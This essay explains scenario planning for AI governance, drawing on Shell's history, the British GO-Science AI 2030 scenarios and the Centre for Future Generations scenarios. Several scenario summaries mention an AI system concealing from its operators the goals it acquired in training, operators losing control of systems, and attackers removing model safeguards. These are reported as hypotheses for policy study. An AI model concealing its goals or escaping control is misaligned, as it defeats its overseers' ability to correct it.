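# Scenario planning for governing technologies that may change abruptly

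## What is scenario planning, and why is it used for new technology?

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write a small set of contrasting accounts of how the world could develop, then ask what a proposed decision would lead to in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the 1950s, when the French government, the American military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute closely tied to that military, began using it. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Governments and research institutes now apply it to transformative technologies, which could change the economy or society on the scale of industrialisation, and above all to advanced AI. Such technologies are hard to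 plan for because their development may break with the past trend, either in a sudden jump or through a lasting change in its pace or causes, which planners call a discontinuity.

### Scenarios, forecasts and visions

Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of the word and concluded that writers in the field agree on its meaning much more than they often claim. In their synthesis, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. Most of the definitions came from a single school of practice, which may explain some of the agreement, but their core is usable. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold, which its writers offer as plausible and not as a prediction.

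Suppose a government must decide this year whether to set up an office that licenses the developers of the most capable AI systems. A forecast, which is a statement of what will happen or will probably happen, gives the government one line to plan along. Its analysts might extend the recent rate of improvement, conclude that AI systems will be able to do some dangerous kind of work in five years' time, and recommend opening the office in four. A vision is a picture of the future that somebody wants. Ministers might describe a country where AI systems assist in every clinic and no serious accident has happened, and write licence conditions meant to bring that country about. (Working backwards from the desired future to the steps that lead there is called backcasting.)

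With scenarios, the same officials would write several accounts of the future. In one, progress continues at its recent pace. In another, it stalls because computing power becomes too expensive. In a third, AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, and several years' worth of progress happens in one year. Without having to choose among these accounts, the officials ask how the licensing office would fare in each. They might find that a staff adequate for steady progress would have too little to do if progress stalled and would be overwhelmed within months if it accelerated. That would be a reason to start small and to write a law that lets the office grow at short notice, a conclusion they would not have reached from either the forecast or the vision. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) makes the same distinction, describing scenarios as "not projections,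 predictions, or preferences".

All this is extra work, and for many decisions a forecast is enough. An insurer does not know whose house will burn down, but it has a usable frequency of fires. The case for scenarios is strongest under deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the standard definition, under which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

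- the right model of how the main forces in a system relate to one another;
- the probabilities of the important variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The licensing decision could easily involve all of them. Researchers may disagree about whether progress depends mainly on computing power or on new ideas, and any probability given for the acceleration will then reflect only one side's view. Even if they settled this, a hospital and a defence ministry could still weigh a two-year delay differently. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), proposed that planners in this position ask which actions today are consistent with their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that under such conditions predictions can undermine trust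 and hinder good decisions.

### From nuclear war to the oil market

Herman Kahn, a defence strategist at RAND, brought the word "scenario" into planning. He was notorious for arguing that thermonuclear war was possible and that a country could survive it. Nobody had fought such a war, so he had no record to extrapolate from and wrote out hypothetical sequences of events instead. The name came from the humorist Leo Rosten, after Hollywood had replaced "scenario" with "screenplay". In the account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, Kahn liked the old word because it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting.

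Kahn and Anthony Wiener defended the practice in their book *The Year 2000* (1967), in a passage available as the Hudson Institute's *the use of scenarios*. They describe a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. It mainly helps counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming the future will be like the present even when everyone knows the two will differ. To critics who called scenarios divorced from reality, they replied that nobody can be sure of this when the reality has not happened yet. That reply would defend a bad scenario as well as a good one, but they accept that critics may fault particular scenarios. They ask that a scenario start from a reasonable version of the present and that the people in it behave believably. But they warn planners against considering only the most plausible cases, since events tend to unfold in ways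 that most observers would have rejected in advance.

By the end of the 1960s Kahn was selling this approach to companies as director of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, writes that corporate planners were receptive because they had come to suspect that their forecasts could only extend past trends. Energy companies, for instance, had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power based on growth forecasts, and were left with chronic overcapacity.

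Edward Newland and Pierre Wack did this work at Shell, according to a history in Harvard Business Review (2013). Wack explained the method in two articles for the same magazine in 1985. In the earlier one, *Scenarios* (1985), he argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. They usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so people come to trust them in quiet years, but they fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but output fell by 1.8%.

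Wack's first scenarios were not much help. Shell's French company did not know how much natural gas would be available or whether France would loosen an oil regime that favoured national companies. Combining two answers to each question produced four scenarios, which led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. Wack's team later presented Shell's top management with a set that was internally consistent and covered a wide span of futures, but the managers could not use it to decide what to do. Wack thought the scenarios gave them only raw uncertainties and no basis for exercising judgment. He did not blame a fear of uncertainty, because the managers routinely staked millions of dollars on exploratory drilling, where they had geological theory to reason with.

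The remedy was to separate predetermined elements from critical uncertainties. A predetermined element is a development whose cause has already occurred, or almost certainly will, so planners treat it as fixed and keep it the same in every scenario. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, an observer knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. A critical uncertainty is a factor that greatly affects the outcome but whose course nobody knows.

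Wack's team sorted the oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much extra revenue they could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and many uses for more revenue. Saudi Arabia had the oil, but producing as much as Western companies expected would have earned its government far more than it could use. Indonesia had many uses for the money but too little oil. The countries able to meet importers' projected demand therefore had no motive to do so. By 1973 the team regarded a rapid price rise as predetermined, but its date, its size and the reactions of governments as uncertain. This caution was justified, because the 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, and the embargo came in the autumn of 1973.

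Calling something "predetermined" is still a judgment about how a system works. Wack's team made that judgment only after ruling out two ways the outcome could be avoided: the discovery of new oil reserves on the scale of the Middle East's in a region that could absorb the revenue, or consuming countries seizing producing ones. Nearly all of this story comes from Wack himself, writing twelve years later about his own department, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it helped Shell.

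For the licensing office, data centres already under construction could reasonably count as a predetermined element, since most of their computing power will come into service whatever happens in research. Whether more computing power will keep producing better systems is a critical uncertainty. Burt and Wright observe in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* that predetermined elements have since received little attention. This neglect matters because a planner who treats everything as uncertain will produce the kind of scenarios that Shell's managers could not use.

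Shell's approach became the default, but it has plenty of company. There are more than two dozen techniques for developing scenarios, according to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), and most practitioners do not know it. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, group the methods into three schools:

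- **Intuitive logics**, the school of Kahn and Wack, relies on workshops in which participants reason about driving forces and write plausible stories.
- ***La prospective***, the French school, treats the work as a formal analysis, often with quantified data and computer models, and concerns itself with the futures people prefer.
- **Probabilistic modified trends** covers two techniques that work with estimated probabilities: trend-impact analysis extrapolates a trend and then adjusts it for events that might disturb it, and cross-impact analysis estimates how the occurrence of one event would change the chances of others.

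### Why governments plan before they know the effects

One reason to plan ahead is that waiting to regulate a technology until its effects are visible goes badly. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in 1980, in an argument now called the Collingridge dilemma, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when society can still control a technology, it does not know enough about the harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

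*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the two halves have a common cause. A technology's effects become evident as people deploy it at scale and rearrange their lives around it, and the same process creates groups with an interest in keeping it. The licensing office would face both halves. Before an AI system's release, it would have little except conjecture to support a strict condition. Once half the country's firms depended on the system, the office would have evidence, but those firms would have reason to resist the condition.

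Collingridge's remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several technical options open so that society does not rely on one, and making decisions corrigible, meaning that people can discover and correct mistakes. For example, he preferred a system of many small units to one with a few very large units dependent on specialised and expensive infrastructure. He did not think better prediction was the solution. Scenarios fit this approach because, although they cannot supply the missing knowledge, they let officials work out, while change is still easy, which harms would call for which legal powers and which commitments would be hard to undo.

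Regulators can control many technologies' risks despite the dilemma, which would rule this out if taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites four decades of environmental and safety regulation that mostly worked. Many new technologies cause harm through familiar mechanisms. For example, a factory process may be new while the chemistry of its emissions is well understood. Civil aviation and nuclear power were less well understood, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Risks are harder to control when the mechanism of harm is newly identified, when the risks depend heavily on how people and institutions respond, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. Advanced AI plausibly meets all three conditions.

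Even in the good record, regulation usually lagged behind the harm before catching up. The article counts this as success only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. An abrupt change in the technology itself also shortens the time regulators have to catch up, so plans that officials have already thought through become more valuable.

### What planners use scenarios for

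Some scenario exercises are purely exploratory. They aim to raise awareness, loosen habits of thought and understand how social processes influence one another. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) examined about 70 scenario studies in *An updated scenario typology*. They note that in exploratory work the process often matters as much as the product, and that some groups discard the scenarios at the end.

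In other exercises, called stress tests, planners run an existing policy proposal through each scenario and look for where it fails. Shell did a version of this in 1973. Wack and his colleagues had decided that an oil shock was coming, but they also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it was delayed by five years and by fifteen, the typical times needed to bring a new facility into service and to pay it off. They used the phantoms to measure the company's regret if it prepared for a shock that did not come. Regret here means the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result that any available policy would have had there. Exploratory scenarios are often too general for stress tests. Shell therefore wrote global scenarios first, as van Notten and colleagues report, and drew on them to write narrower sets about the strategic questions facing individual operating companies.

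Scenarios can also help people who disagree to reach some agreement, or at least to argue in the same terms. Participants can discuss what would follow from a given future without sharing a forecast or a goal. The best-known example is the Mont Fleur exercise on South Africa's future after apartheid. The effect within Shell was more modest but still useful to a decentralised company, because managers from Finland to New Zealand knew what their colleagues meant by "the rapids", the planners' name for the turbulent years ahead.

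Seeking agreement can limit exploration, because people who must endorse a set of scenarios have reason to remove the ones they find outlandish. Wack thought it essential to include a "surprise-free" scenario close to what managers already believed, although in his experience such a future rarely came to pass. He thought managers shown only unfamiliar futures would feel threatened and reject the whole exercise.

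## How is a set of scenarios built?

Once planners have separated predetermined elements from critical uncertainties, they have to turn the uncertainties into a few stories. This is difficult largely because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added uncertainty. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four combinations, which a group can write up in an afternoon, but ten give 1,024, which is more than anyone will read.

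### The two-axis method

The simplest solution is to keep only two uncertainties. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* describes this as one of the best-known and simplest scenario techniques, and the British government's *Scenarios: facilitation worksheet* (2024) sets it out as a running order for a workshop. Together they give these steps:

1. The group lists the forces that could shape the future in question, usually at an earlier session.
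2. It ranks them by importance and by uncertainty, and keeps the two that rank highest.
3. It turns each into an axis by agreeing on two opposite extremes, then crosses the axes to make four quadrants. The worksheet allows 45 to 60 minutes for work on the axes.
4. It describes the world in each quadrant and gives it a name.
5. It works out what each world would mean for the organisation and its stakeholders, and draws up recommendations.

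Suppose the officials planning the AI licensing office build their scenarios from two uncertainties, the speed of progress and the number of leading developers. If progress is fast and one company leads, the office has a single licensee that understands its systems far better than the inspectors do. If progress is fast and many companies compete, applications pile up and a licence may be out of date within months. If progress is slow and one company leads, the office's work resembles ordinary utility regulation. If progress is slow and many companies compete, the main danger may be that the cost of a licence drives out the small ones.

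The two axes should be independent, according to the glossary in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios from the British Government Office for Science. If the officials had chosen AI capability and AI adoption as their axes, two of the four quadrants would have been hard to fill, because people mostly adopt systems that work.

Even with well-chosen axes, every other important factor has to fit into the stories as background. Wack's unsuccessful first scenarios for Shell's French company had this structure. FoAM also warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. This is a handicap when the technology may depart from its past trend, because a group that stretches today's trends in both directions can still miss a change in what drives them.

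### Combining more factors

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI, uses the term "strategic parameters" for the features of the world that largely determine which policies are appropriate or viable. It starts from two exercises that each vary one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, will arrive in about five years, in about twenty, or not soon enough to disrupt business as usual. The AI company Anthropic considered whether making advanced AI safe will be easy, moderately hard or close to impossible. Combining the two gives a grid of nine scenarios.

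Considering parameters together in the grid can reverse a judgment that looks obvious when each is considered separately. For example, if safety proves easy, AGI in five years might be better than AGI in twenty because the benefits would come sooner, even though most planners would prefer the later date for the extra time to prepare.

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination only up to about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied whether the EU could enforce its competition law under different courses of AI development. They had four variables with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. They assessed the law against each variable separately, which kept the work feasible but lost nearly all the information about how the variables interact.

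Morphological analysis preserves the interactions between factors. Planners give each factor a few possible values, then compare the values two at a time and ask whether both could hold in the same world. Each pair they reject eliminates every combination that contains it. Six factors with five values each produce 15,625 combinations, but planners have only 375 pairs to compare, and each rejected pair rules out 625 combinations. Some contradictions appear only when three values are combined, so planners may need to check triplets as well.

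Kilian and colleagues applied the method to 14 parameters of advanced AI, which together allowed 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter, used a computer to find combinations that captured clusters in the answers, and ended up with four scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that the scenarios can be no better as predictions than the expert forecasts behind them. Any blind spot that most of the experts share will carry over into the scenarios.

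### The British scenarios for 2030

GO-Science combined the two approaches in 2023. It took the workshop format from its own guide, now *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), and used morphological analysis to handle more than two axes. It published the result in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

More than 70 experts took part. The team settled on five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, the level of use, and geopolitics. It defined two plausible but extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team then tested each outcome against every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

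The vote therefore removed eight combinations that had passed the team's own check. These futures were possible but seemed less useful to write about, so a future's absence from the final five is not evidence that it cannot happen.

By 2026 the scenarios needed revising. GO-Science, working with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, kept the original uncertainties with some changes. The main change was to separate job losses from adoption, because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. This gave six uncertainties, and the team scored each from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two extremes. The ends of the scales are relative to the present and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

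For the five new scenarios, the team rewrote four from 2023 rather than starting again from the 15,625 combinations that the six five-point scales give. It added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

It sorted the five into three capability trajectories, defined against the trends of early 2026:

- **Progress slows.** AI systems outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks. They write nearly all code, but they struggle with open-ended work and need people to step in from time to time.
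- **Progress continues.** AI systems match an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete some projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. They automate much of AI research, but with diminishing returns as computing power and good data run short.
- **Progress takes off.** AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement.

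Whether these labels fit the measured trends is a separate question. The narratives assign the following scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
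| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and a market correction hits AI companies. Firms use AI widely but allow it little autonomy, and job losses are mostly among junior staff. Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn, but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, come close to the best proprietary systems. These models spread the economic benefits and reduce dependence on the United States, but attackers can remove their safeguards, and operators occasionally lose control of systems altogether.

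The two scenarios of continued progress differ mainly in who benefits. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, and earlier accidents have persuaded allied countries to adopt common safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading AI systems, firms automate much of the work that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The systems are mostly safe, as in Augmented Growth, but British unemployment reaches recession levels and the profits go abroad.

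The Take-Off scenario has no such counterpart. In it, a partnership between the American government and American companies controls the best AI systems, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety because they fear losing the race. The leading system controls critical systems and conceals from its operators the goals it acquired during training.

GO-Science attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios. It also leaves out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy to each one and see what changes.

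### A second set, built from yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that were relevant to major decisions and as causally independent of one another as possible. It then turned each into a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact threshold. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. A multilateral safety agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding limits on developing the most powerful models.

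Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team rejected pairs and triplets of answers, and its reasons were of quite different kinds:

- It ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, unless a treaty existed. A front-runner is at least a year ahead of everyone, and a narrow lead is less than a year, so the two conflict if the front-runner is American. A Chinese front-runner would not produce the same contradiction.
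- It ruled out an escalating arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a national security priority. This is a claim about how governments behave, and a doubtful one, since states have raced towards weapons that nobody yet possessed.
- It left out a future in which methods for aligning very capable AI do not exist but automated research does not exist either, because the danger would then be less pressing.
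- It left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. The team accepted that this future was plausible, but considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set manageable.

Taken literally, these four exclusions would still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Most of the reduction to about ten storylines must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably the next stage, where the team grouped similar futures. It took a core story, such as automated research, a thin American lead and no treaty, and asked whether changing another answer would alter the decisions policymakers faced. If not, it did not write up the variant separately. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that this eliminated some nuanced versions.

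One factor the team dropped earlier was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. The team reasoned that this would matter mostly because it would make misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, more likely. That seems too narrow for governance, because a jump that takes a month would end before most licensing offices could process an application, whether or not the resulting system was aligned.

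Twenty outside experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was just as credible, so the team gave the scenario an ending for each outcome.

Like the licensing example, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its final set of scenarios on two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development. The five core scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has two endings, making ten possible futures.

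The scenarios run year by year, and a single event can decide which of two endings follows. In Plateau, progress has stalled by 2027 for lack of good data, and the leading company is counting on a training run five times larger than any public one before it. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors flee, and society slowly absorbs the AI it already has. In the other, the run succeeds, and within months a competitor releases an open-weight model of similar ability, a research collective breaks the model's safeguards, and ransomware spreads through retailers and local governments.

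The British scenarios mostly describe conditions in 2030, with a short outlook to 2040. Officials can compare them easily because all five address the same six uncertainties. The Centre's stories are harder to compare, but they show when a government could still have acted. The licensing office could see, for instance, that it had only months between the successful training run and the attacks. But the Centre's stories already include government responses. After the attacks, the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models. Anyone testing a similar ban would first have to remove that one from the story.

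### What the reduction leaves out

A small set of scenarios shows only a few combinations of factors, so readers may think that those factors always go together. In the British set, the highest capability score appears only with the lowest scores for security and cooperation and the highest for labour displacement. If a licensing law fails in Take-Off, officials cannot tell whether the speed of progress, the loss of control or the arms race caused the failure. No scenario in the set combines very rapid progress with systems that remain under control. The 2023 version of Take-Off scored 4 for safety, but GO-Science lowered the score to 1 when it merged in a scenario about misaligned AI.

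Adoption raises the same problem. All three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5, even though GO-Science says very capable AI could have low adoption if law, culture or limited access held back its use. Officials can partly fix this, because GO-Science describes the three capability trajectories separately and encourages departments to build their own narratives from them. The licensing team could start with the take-off trajectory, assume good security, and see whether its law still fails.

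A better remedy would be to choose the set systematically from the start. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) propose doing this with a program based on automated planning, a field of computer science in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. The analyst specifies the actors, what they want, which events can happen, what each event requires and what it changes. Polyscene then considers every sequence of events that fits within a budget, which is the maximum number of events in a story, rather than searching for a sequence that reaches a goal.

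A sequence counts as a scenario only if it passes four tests:

- **Plausibility:** the actors have reasons for what they do, and the events connect into one story.
- **Consistency:** the story never breaks the analyst's rules about what can be true at the same time.
- **Relevance:** something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it started.
- **Challenge:** the outcome differs from the one the organisation expects.

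The analyst also names the drivers, the factors whose final values distinguish one future from another. The program returns exactly one scenario for each combination of final driver values it can reach within the budget. It does not rank the scenarios by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures over strange ones.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified oil crisis that begins in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region is at war. If each sequence can have at most three events, the basic rules allow 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Only two pass all the tests. In one, war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. A split cartel in a region at war would take four events, which exceeds the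 limit. The remaining outcome, a united cartel at peace, fails the challenge test because it was what Shell expected, though Wack would have kept it as the "surprise-free" scenario.

The larger test concerned China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, and since each pair can be at war or not, there are 32,768 possible outcomes. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, the program could reach eight of them within five events, and eleven within seven. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and each is the endpoint of a scenario in the set of eight. This is encouraging, but the researchers built the model after the fact and do not present the comparison as a standalone test.

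The rule about distinct outcomes would be too weak for the British scenarios, because all 15,625 combinations would count as different, even two that differed by only one point on adoption. Some older planning programs that Abdelwahed and colleagues review instead require a minimum distance between any two results. A crude distance for the British set is the sum of the differences between two scenarios' scores, which can be at most 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 apart, while Transformation Economy and Take-Off are only 8 apart. The sum treats a point of security as equal to a point of adoption, which few ministers would accept, but a team could at least use it to see which scenarios are close together before the experts vote.

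A program of this kind can only search the futures its model allows. If it is limited to five events, it misses any future that requires more, and it can never include an event the analyst did not think to write down. In a second case study, on shipping routes, the set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the halts in factory production that followed in January 2024.

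## Why not plan for a single desired future?

Many scenario planners advise officials against agreeing on a good future first, then working out and taking the steps to reach it. This approach can look simpler because officials have to decide what they want even when they have a good set of scenarios. But some of the planners' objections apply to planning for the future officials expect rather than the one they want.

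### The expected future and the desired one

Scenario planners use the term "official future" for the future an organisation expects. Some organisations publish theirs as a forecast, but more often it is an unstated assumption in budgets, hiring plans and computer models. *Beyond the Crises* (Wilkinson and Robinson, 2010), a pair of lectures for a Dutch government advisory council, gives an example from the financial crisis. Angela Wilkinson, who had spent nearly ten years in Shell's scenario team, said that banks had built their risk models on the assumption that growth could go on forever and had dismissed signs that it might not.

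An official future is a belief about the world, so evidence can show that it is wrong. Evidence can also show that a desired future is out of reach or would require more than people thought, but whether that future is worth wanting is a question of values.

People confuse the future they expect with the future they want because organisations tend to expect what suits them. The banks, for example, both expected and wanted endless growth. John Robinson, a sustainability researcher at the University of British Columbia, argued that thinking about the future always involves values, which predictive language usually hides. A minister who says that AI will be in every clinic by 2030 could be forecasting, promising or hoping. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) therefore advises planners to explore the range of possible futures before choosing one. Otherwise they may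 choose a future that is little more than an extension of the present.

A scenario exercise can still assume an official future. GO-Science reports that when the British health department adapted the 2030 scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department reasoned that advanced AI would exist anyway, so it should focus on how the health system would use it. This is partly defensible, because even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than today's. But the two scenarios it dropped are the ones where AI still struggles with open-ended work. A hospital plan that relies on AI for such work could succeed in all three remaining scenarios and still fail if progress slows. Dropping Open Frontier also left out cheap, widely available models with removable safeguards, which could cause problems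 for a hospital at any level of AI capability.

### Four objections to a single vision

A government rarely controls the whole path to the future it wants. In the backcasting exercise in GO-Science's toolkit, participants score each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control, and the toolkit warns that many may fall outside it. In British AI policy, many events would be outside the government's control because the leading developers are American and Chinese. If a vision depends on five such events, each with an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. A government can still have goals, but it also needs a plan for when an outside event doesn't happen. This objection to planning for a single future is much weaker when one organisation controls most of the path, as when a hospital replaces its own records system.

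People who agree on a vision may also be agreeing only on its wording. Robinson said he had never met anyone who argued for unsustainability, because people instead dispute what sustainability means. "Safe and beneficial AI" is just as hard to oppose. Robinson demonstrated the problem by having his audience in The Hague plan for population growth in part of the Vancouver region, in a simulation called Metro Quest. Their top priorities were green space, quiet neighbourhoods and low carbon emissions, in that order, followed by a lower cost of living and large homes. They chose to house the new residents in areas that were already built up. The simulation showed improvements on three of the five priorities, but the neighbourhoods became noisier and the large homes did not appear.

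Robinson thinks the valuable part is the argument that follows such a result. The objection therefore applies mainly to visions that stop at a list of goals. If planners work out the trade-offs, a vision may expose disagreement better than a set of scenarios, because people can discuss scenarios at length without saying what they want.

A plan that closely fits one future, whether desired or feared, may do badly in others. A ministry that planned only around *AI 2027*, a detailed story of one rapid course of AI development, could have the wrong staff and deadlines if progress took twice as long. This matters more when commitments are hard to undo. But some goals require commitments. A country that wants an electricity grid without fossil fuels has to build particular power lines in particular places, and it can't do that while keeping every option open.

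Finally, people committed to a vision have reasons to explain away news that it is failing. Wilkinson argues that an organisation's purpose, attitude to risk and power structure can keep its members ignorant of things outsiders know. She said that before the financial crisis, the British financial regulator wrote a scenario about a "Black Rock" type of situation (presumably she meant Northern Rock, a bank that suffered a run in 2007), but it went no further because people thought it too improbable.

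That is a single anecdote, and it concerns an expected future more than a desired one. A vision with dated steps can even make failure easier to see than a vague one would. If the plan is for allied countries to agree on safety tests by 2029, and nobody has started talks by 2028, somebody has to explain why.

### The case for starting from what people want

Backcasting grew out of dissatisfaction with energy forecasts. In the 1970s, forecasters extrapolated rapidly rising demand and concluded that countries would need many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. Amory Lovins and other critics started instead from a society that used little energy and got it from renewable sources, and asked what it would take to get there. Robinson turned this into a method of policy analysis in 1982, and *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed it for changes that take 20 to 100 years. Robinson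 wanted to compare several energy futures by how feasible they were and what they would entail, not to produce a blueprint.

In 1996, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg made probably the best argument for backcasting. Forecasts rest on dominant trends, so they are unlikely to produce solutions that require breaking those trends. If the trends are part of the problem, a planner who starts from them will keep finding ways to live with the problem. Dreborg recommended backcasting for complex, persistent problems that call for major change, if the time horizon is long enough for radical alternatives to develop.

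Exploratory scenarios can have the same weakness. If every scenario in a set assumes that companies race to release AI systems, the policy that does best across the set will be one that copes well with racing. Adam Kahane, who led a team in Shell's scenario department, illustrates the difference between adapting to a situation and changing it in *Transformative Scenario Planning*, published in Ethik und Militär. People in a neighbourhood with a lot of crime can buy locks and alarms, or they can work with others to reduce the crime. Both are reasonable, but someone who treats the crime rate as given will consider only locks and alarms.

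Backcasting is unnecessary when present trends already lead to a good outcome. Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, therefore suggested first comparing the desired future with the best available forecasts, and backcasting only if the forecasts fall short of it.

In the early studies, researchers picked the desirable futures themselves, and Robinson came to think that this work had neglected the question of who chooses the future. In what he calls second-order backcasting, participants state their goals, build a scenario, check it against the goals and try again until the two match. They discuss how to get there only after that. In Chicago in 2009, about 1,500 people did this in 50 workshops, another 4,000 visited a website, and 20,000 used public kiosks. Robinson concedes that the kiosk users had a much shorter experience. A kiosk visit might last a minute or two, while a workshop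 took about half a day.

Current defenders of backcasting do not insist on one fixed vision either. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) reviews 118 publications on backcasting and on prefiguration, the practice of living now by the principles of the society one wants. Both approaches start with the futures people would like and consider feasibility afterwards, and both have become more open to pursuing several directions. The review compares ideas and practices, so it is not evidence that backcasting helps people get closer to the future they chose.

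Researchers in the Netherlands built an approach to governance, called transition management, around desired futures. It is a deliberate attempt to change a large system, such as the national energy supply, over the long term. A group of forerunners from different backgrounds agrees on what the problem is and develops visions of a sustainable system. The group turns these visions into transition scenarios, which explore possible routes to the desired state, and then tests parts of the routes in small experiments. In *Imagining sustainability*, Sondeijker, Geurts and colleagues accept that people can influence a transition but not fully control it. They recommend several transition scenarios so that the group does not commit to one route too early. They acknowledge that practitioners had so far made little use of scenarios, because existing methods seemed unable to handle a change in the structure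 of a whole system.

### Mont Fleur

In February 1990, South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, announced that he would release Nelson Mandela and begin talks on a political transition. Pieter le Roux and Vincent Maphai, two professors at a university aligned with Mandela's African National Congress (ANC), invited 22 influential people to write scenarios together at Mont Fleur. They came from the left and the right, the opposition and the establishment, and many did not trust one another. Kahane led the meetings.

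He asked them what could happen, not what they predicted or wanted. This helped them discard wishful stories. Mosebyane Malatsi of the radical Pan-Africanist Congress described the Chinese army helping the opposition to defeat the government. As soon as he had told the story, he realised it could not happen, and nobody mentioned it again.

The team began with 30 stories and, after two more weekend workshops over six months, agreed on four:

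- **Ostrich:** the white government refuses to negotiate.
- **Lame Duck:** a settlement constrains the new government so tightly that it cannot deal with the country's problems.
- **Icarus:** an unconstrained government ignores fiscal limits and crashes the economy.
- **Flight of the Flamingos:** the country avoids all three mistakes and develops gradually.

The Icarus scenario had the most influence, according to Kahane. It challenged the ANC, whose supporters wanted it to borrow and spend to redress the inequalities of apartheid. When Malatsi and le Roux presented the scenarios to the Pan-Africanist Congress (PAC), a committee member asked why none of them included a successful revolution. Malatsi replied that he had tried but could not tell a convincing story of one within ten years, and nobody on the committee could either. The PAC later gave up its arms and stood for election, and Malatsi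 said that Mont Fleur had directly or indirectly influenced many of the changes.

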